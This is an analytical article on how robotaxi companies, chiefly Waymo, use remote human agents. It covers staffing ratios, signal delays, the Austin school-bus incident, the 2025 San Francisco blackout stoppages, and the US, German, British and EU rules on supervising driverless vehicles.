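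Tesla justifies remote driving as a way to quickly move a badly placed car that would otherwise have to wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports an incident that supports this argument. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car away.

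Waymo has a tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. Specially trained agents in the United States can use it to prompt the car to move off the road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Delay matters more when a person drives the car remotely. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and less than 30 centimetres at 2 miles per hour. The driver's reaction time adds to these distances.

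The table combines the companies' letters with delays that some of them gave Markey's office later.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
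| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | At worst 333 ms |

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad, in the Philippines. Markey's office treats the longer communication delay as a safety risk. This objection seems weak when agents only give the cars advice, because an extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to look and reply. The delay would matter much more if the agents drove the cars remotely.

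### What 43 cars per agent means

At a Senate hearing in early February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer declined to say how many remote staff the company had, Futurism reports. On 17 February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

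The figure of 43 cars per agent includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drove more than four million miles a week, an average of about 24,000 miles an hour. If a car in service averages 15 miles per hour, a guess that includes stops, about 1,600 cars were on the road on average. That is 23 per agent, though the number must be higher at busy times.

The ratio also limits how much help the cars can get, but it doesn't show how often they request it. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 34 of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. If a request took 30 seconds and agents were busy 70% of the time, each could answer 84 requests an hour, or about 2.5 per ride. The same staff could also handle one request per hundred rides, but they would then be idle almost all day.

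Waymo's fleet has grown since then. The company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). With 70 agents on duty, that would be about 57 cars per agent, but Waymo said in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, so the figure of 70 may be out of date.

### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked how often cars request help and how often the answer changes what a car does. None of the seven companies told him, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports. He also asked about incidents that remote assistance had contributed to and requested internal policies, such as staffing ratios and limits on what staff may do.

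Waymo calls these figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also argues that a raw count of requests would mean little, because the car resolves most of them before an agent replies. May Mobility says that companies measure remote sessions differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Nuro cites security, privacy and commercial secrets.

The objections to a raw count are reasonable, but they don't apply to the other half of Markey's question. The share of requests in which a person's answer changed the car's plan would leave out those the car resolved alone. A common definition would also address May Mobility's concern. The argument about competitors is harder to dismiss, since a falling rate of requests would show rivals how fast the software is improving.

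Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, a drop it attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. These are shares of an undisclosed total, so they don't show whether remote interactions have become less frequent. Motional also says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars.

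The companies were more open about working conditions, which differ widely. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's staff work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they are tired, and the software sends their requests to someone else.

### A wrong answer beside a school bus

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a mistake that a Waymo agent made during an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026.

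At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash, and nobody was hurt.

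The car had correctly stopped for the bus, but its request for help led it to drive on. Waymo says its cars can refuse unsafe advice, but that safeguard works only if the car can tell that the advice is unsafe. A car can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, for example, but here it was asking about the fact it needed to judge the answer, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong one. For this type of question, a safer rule would keep the car stopped until a second agent confirmed the answer or the bus drove away.

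Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether the connection was slow. Waymo accepts Philippine licences for its agents in the Philippines, but the agent in this case worked from Michigan, so the case isn't evidence against using staff abroad. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause because the bus was standing still with its arms out. The NTSB has not yet determined why the mistake happened.

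Remote assistance may not explain the other cases. Austin's school district has reported several Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since the school year began in 2025, but the NTSB describes a remote agent's answer only in the January case. A month before that case, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. A software update can't prevent an agent's mistake unless it changes when the car requests help or how it uses the answer.

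In its letter to Markey, dated five weeks after this incident, Waymo treated his question about crashes and near misses involving remote assistance as confidential. The agent's answer became public when the NTSB released its account on 3 March. Waymo might argue that passing a bus without a crash didn't count as a near miss, but Markey couldn't judge that from the letter.

The case also bears on a dispute about whether such agents are drivers. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who studies driverless car safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person can count as a driver by supplying a single additional input, even without an accelerator pedal. He suggests that a Waymo car waiting for help might briefly drop to Level 2, the category for driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise.

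Waymo replies that its agents give advice that the car can use or reject. It also cites a 2025 audit in which the certification company TÜV SÜD examined whether the agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo (2025) presents the audit as part of a wider independent check of its safety programme. Meeting an industry definition doesn't settle who is legally a driver. The agent in Austin didn't steer, but their one-word answer determined whether the car obeyed the law.

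### The San Francisco blackout

Fortune (2025) reports that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before crossing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed some answers. Cars stopped while they waited, some in the middle of intersections.

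*CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (Mass Transit, 2026) describes part of the response, drawing on text messages obtained by the *San Francisco Chronicle*. At 4 p.m. Waymo told the newspaper that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6:00. At 8:24 Mawakana wrote that the reported locations were clear and that all cars had pulled over or were returning to base.

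The full extent emerged later. In January a Waymo representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, officials gave more detail. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports these figures:

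- More than 1,500 cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes.
- People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders did so at least twice.
- At least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters met blocked routes on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that the 1,500 stalled cars were stuck for two minutes or more. That would be about half of the 3,067 cars in Waymo's recall that month, but the fleet was spread over several cities, so the 1,500 may count some cars more than once. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

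### Too few agents or lost connections

Waymo's main explanation is that the requests overwhelmed its agents. A second possibility is that the cars couldn't reach the agents. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. On the Monday after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson said that the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, according to LightSource. Waymo's post the next day mentions only the spike in requests.

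Overload is the better-supported explanation. Waymo repeated it to the state in January and to the city in March, and its phone line for first responders was also jammed. Cars without any connection should have behaved differently, because Waymo says such cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

But a single wave of requests doesn't explain the longest delays. If 70 agents each took 30 seconds per answer, they would clear 1,500 simultaneous requests in about 11 minutes. Some cars may have had to ask again at the next dark traffic light, or waited on a slow connection. Others may have received an answer but had no room to move. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if agents handle each car's request separately.

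Waymo could largely settle the question by publishing the times at which each request reached an agent and each answer reached the car. At the March hearing, it declined to say even how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The two explanations call for different remedies. More agents would shorten a queue but would not help a car without a network connection. Waymo's main change is to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This helps in both cases because the cars need to request confirmation less often. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small.

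With fewer checks, more also depends on the car's own decisions at a dark signal. The 7,000 successful crossings offer some reassurance, but Waymo didn't say how many attempts failed or how many of the successes an agent had confirmed, so the figure can't be turned into an error rate.

Waymo also revised its procedures for power cuts, gave hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems. It told the city that it could now bring in more staff during major incidents, but gave no numbers. City agencies wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the hearing.

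### What the critics asked for

Missy Cummings led the OPS-USERS experiments and has advised the US road safety regulator. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she said the federal government should regulate remote operations. She wants companies to have backup staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

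At the hearing, a Waymo manager answered that the company analyses demand closely and can add agents when it rises. Waymo also has four centres that can take over one another's work. Neither measure fully addresses Cummings's point. Having four centres protects the service if one fails, but in the blackout demand rose at all four at once. Adding agents helps only if they arrive before the streets fill up, and Waymo hasn't shown how quickly it can add them.

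An earthquake would be harder for robotaxis to handle than the blackout because it could break mobile connections and block roads at the same time. The cars would need a safe fallback that works without a remote agent or a clear route.

### The stoppages of July and November 2026

Press accounts of later stoppages don't establish that remote assistance played a part. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July, crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars, and some ran out of battery power. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that roadside crews and tow trucks removed them. Faster answers from remote agents would have helped little if the cars had nowhere to go, but an agent who knew of the closures could have kept them out of the area. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor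 took the matter up with the state.

On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections again. One stopped in a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers steered round it. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had tightened its weather rules in May after some cars drove into floodwater in Texas, so the cars in San Francisco may have been following stricter limits.

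Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm arrived. In December 2025 it had paused only after its cars were in the way. Pausing early means passengers lose their rides, but cars that stay off the road don't send requests for assistance or block ambulances.

The freeway incidents of the same month may reflect the opposite problem, in which cars don't recognize that they need help. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the construction zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries.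 There is no public information on whether the cars asked for help first, but if they didn't, more agents would have made no difference.

### Who must be available, and what they may decide

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, requires companies to run a phone line from July 2026 on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. In the blackout, one dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. The 30-second limit does not cover requests from cars, so a company could meet it while its cars waited in intersections. The DMV also regulates the training of remote staff, and at the time of the blackout it was drafting further rules for remote drivers. It can restrict a service that it considers dangerous, as the freeway ban shows.

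The office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that the United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance. Some federal rules do cover parts of it. Companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the exemption that lets Zoox demonstrate its purpose-built robotaxi sets training and reporting requirements for remote staff. Markey's office has asked NHTSA to investigate and says the senator is working on a bill to restrict the use of remote operators. The National Transportation Safety Board intends to issue recommendations after its school bus investigation, but it can't order companies to follow them.

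Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every driverless vehicle to have a human "technical supervisor". When the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and supplies the information needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The vehicle must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger someone. The supervisor can also deactivate the vehicle, and must contact the passengers if it puts itself into a safe stop.

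This is close to what Waymo says it does voluntarily, but German law requires it and specifies who is responsible for the approval. The law might not have prevented either of Waymo's failures, because a German supervisor could also misjudge a school bus and the Act doesn't limit the number of vehicles per supervisor.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an organization, the licensed operator, to detect and respond to problems during any journey without a responsible person in the vehicle. The Act does not set a staffing level or a response time for emergencies, but it leaves the details to later regulations, which could. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force from the second half of 2027.

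### European rules for other robots

The EU's AI Act applies similar ideas to other machines, though road vehicles with EU type approval are largely outside these rules. High-risk AI systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under a July 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

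The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines such as farm or warehouse robots. Where a machine needs a remote supervisor, the regulation limits that person to starting it, stopping it, or moving it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine must alert them to danger. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active. A robot under this rule can't do what the drones in OPS-USERS do and continue with its old plan when it loses its supervisor.
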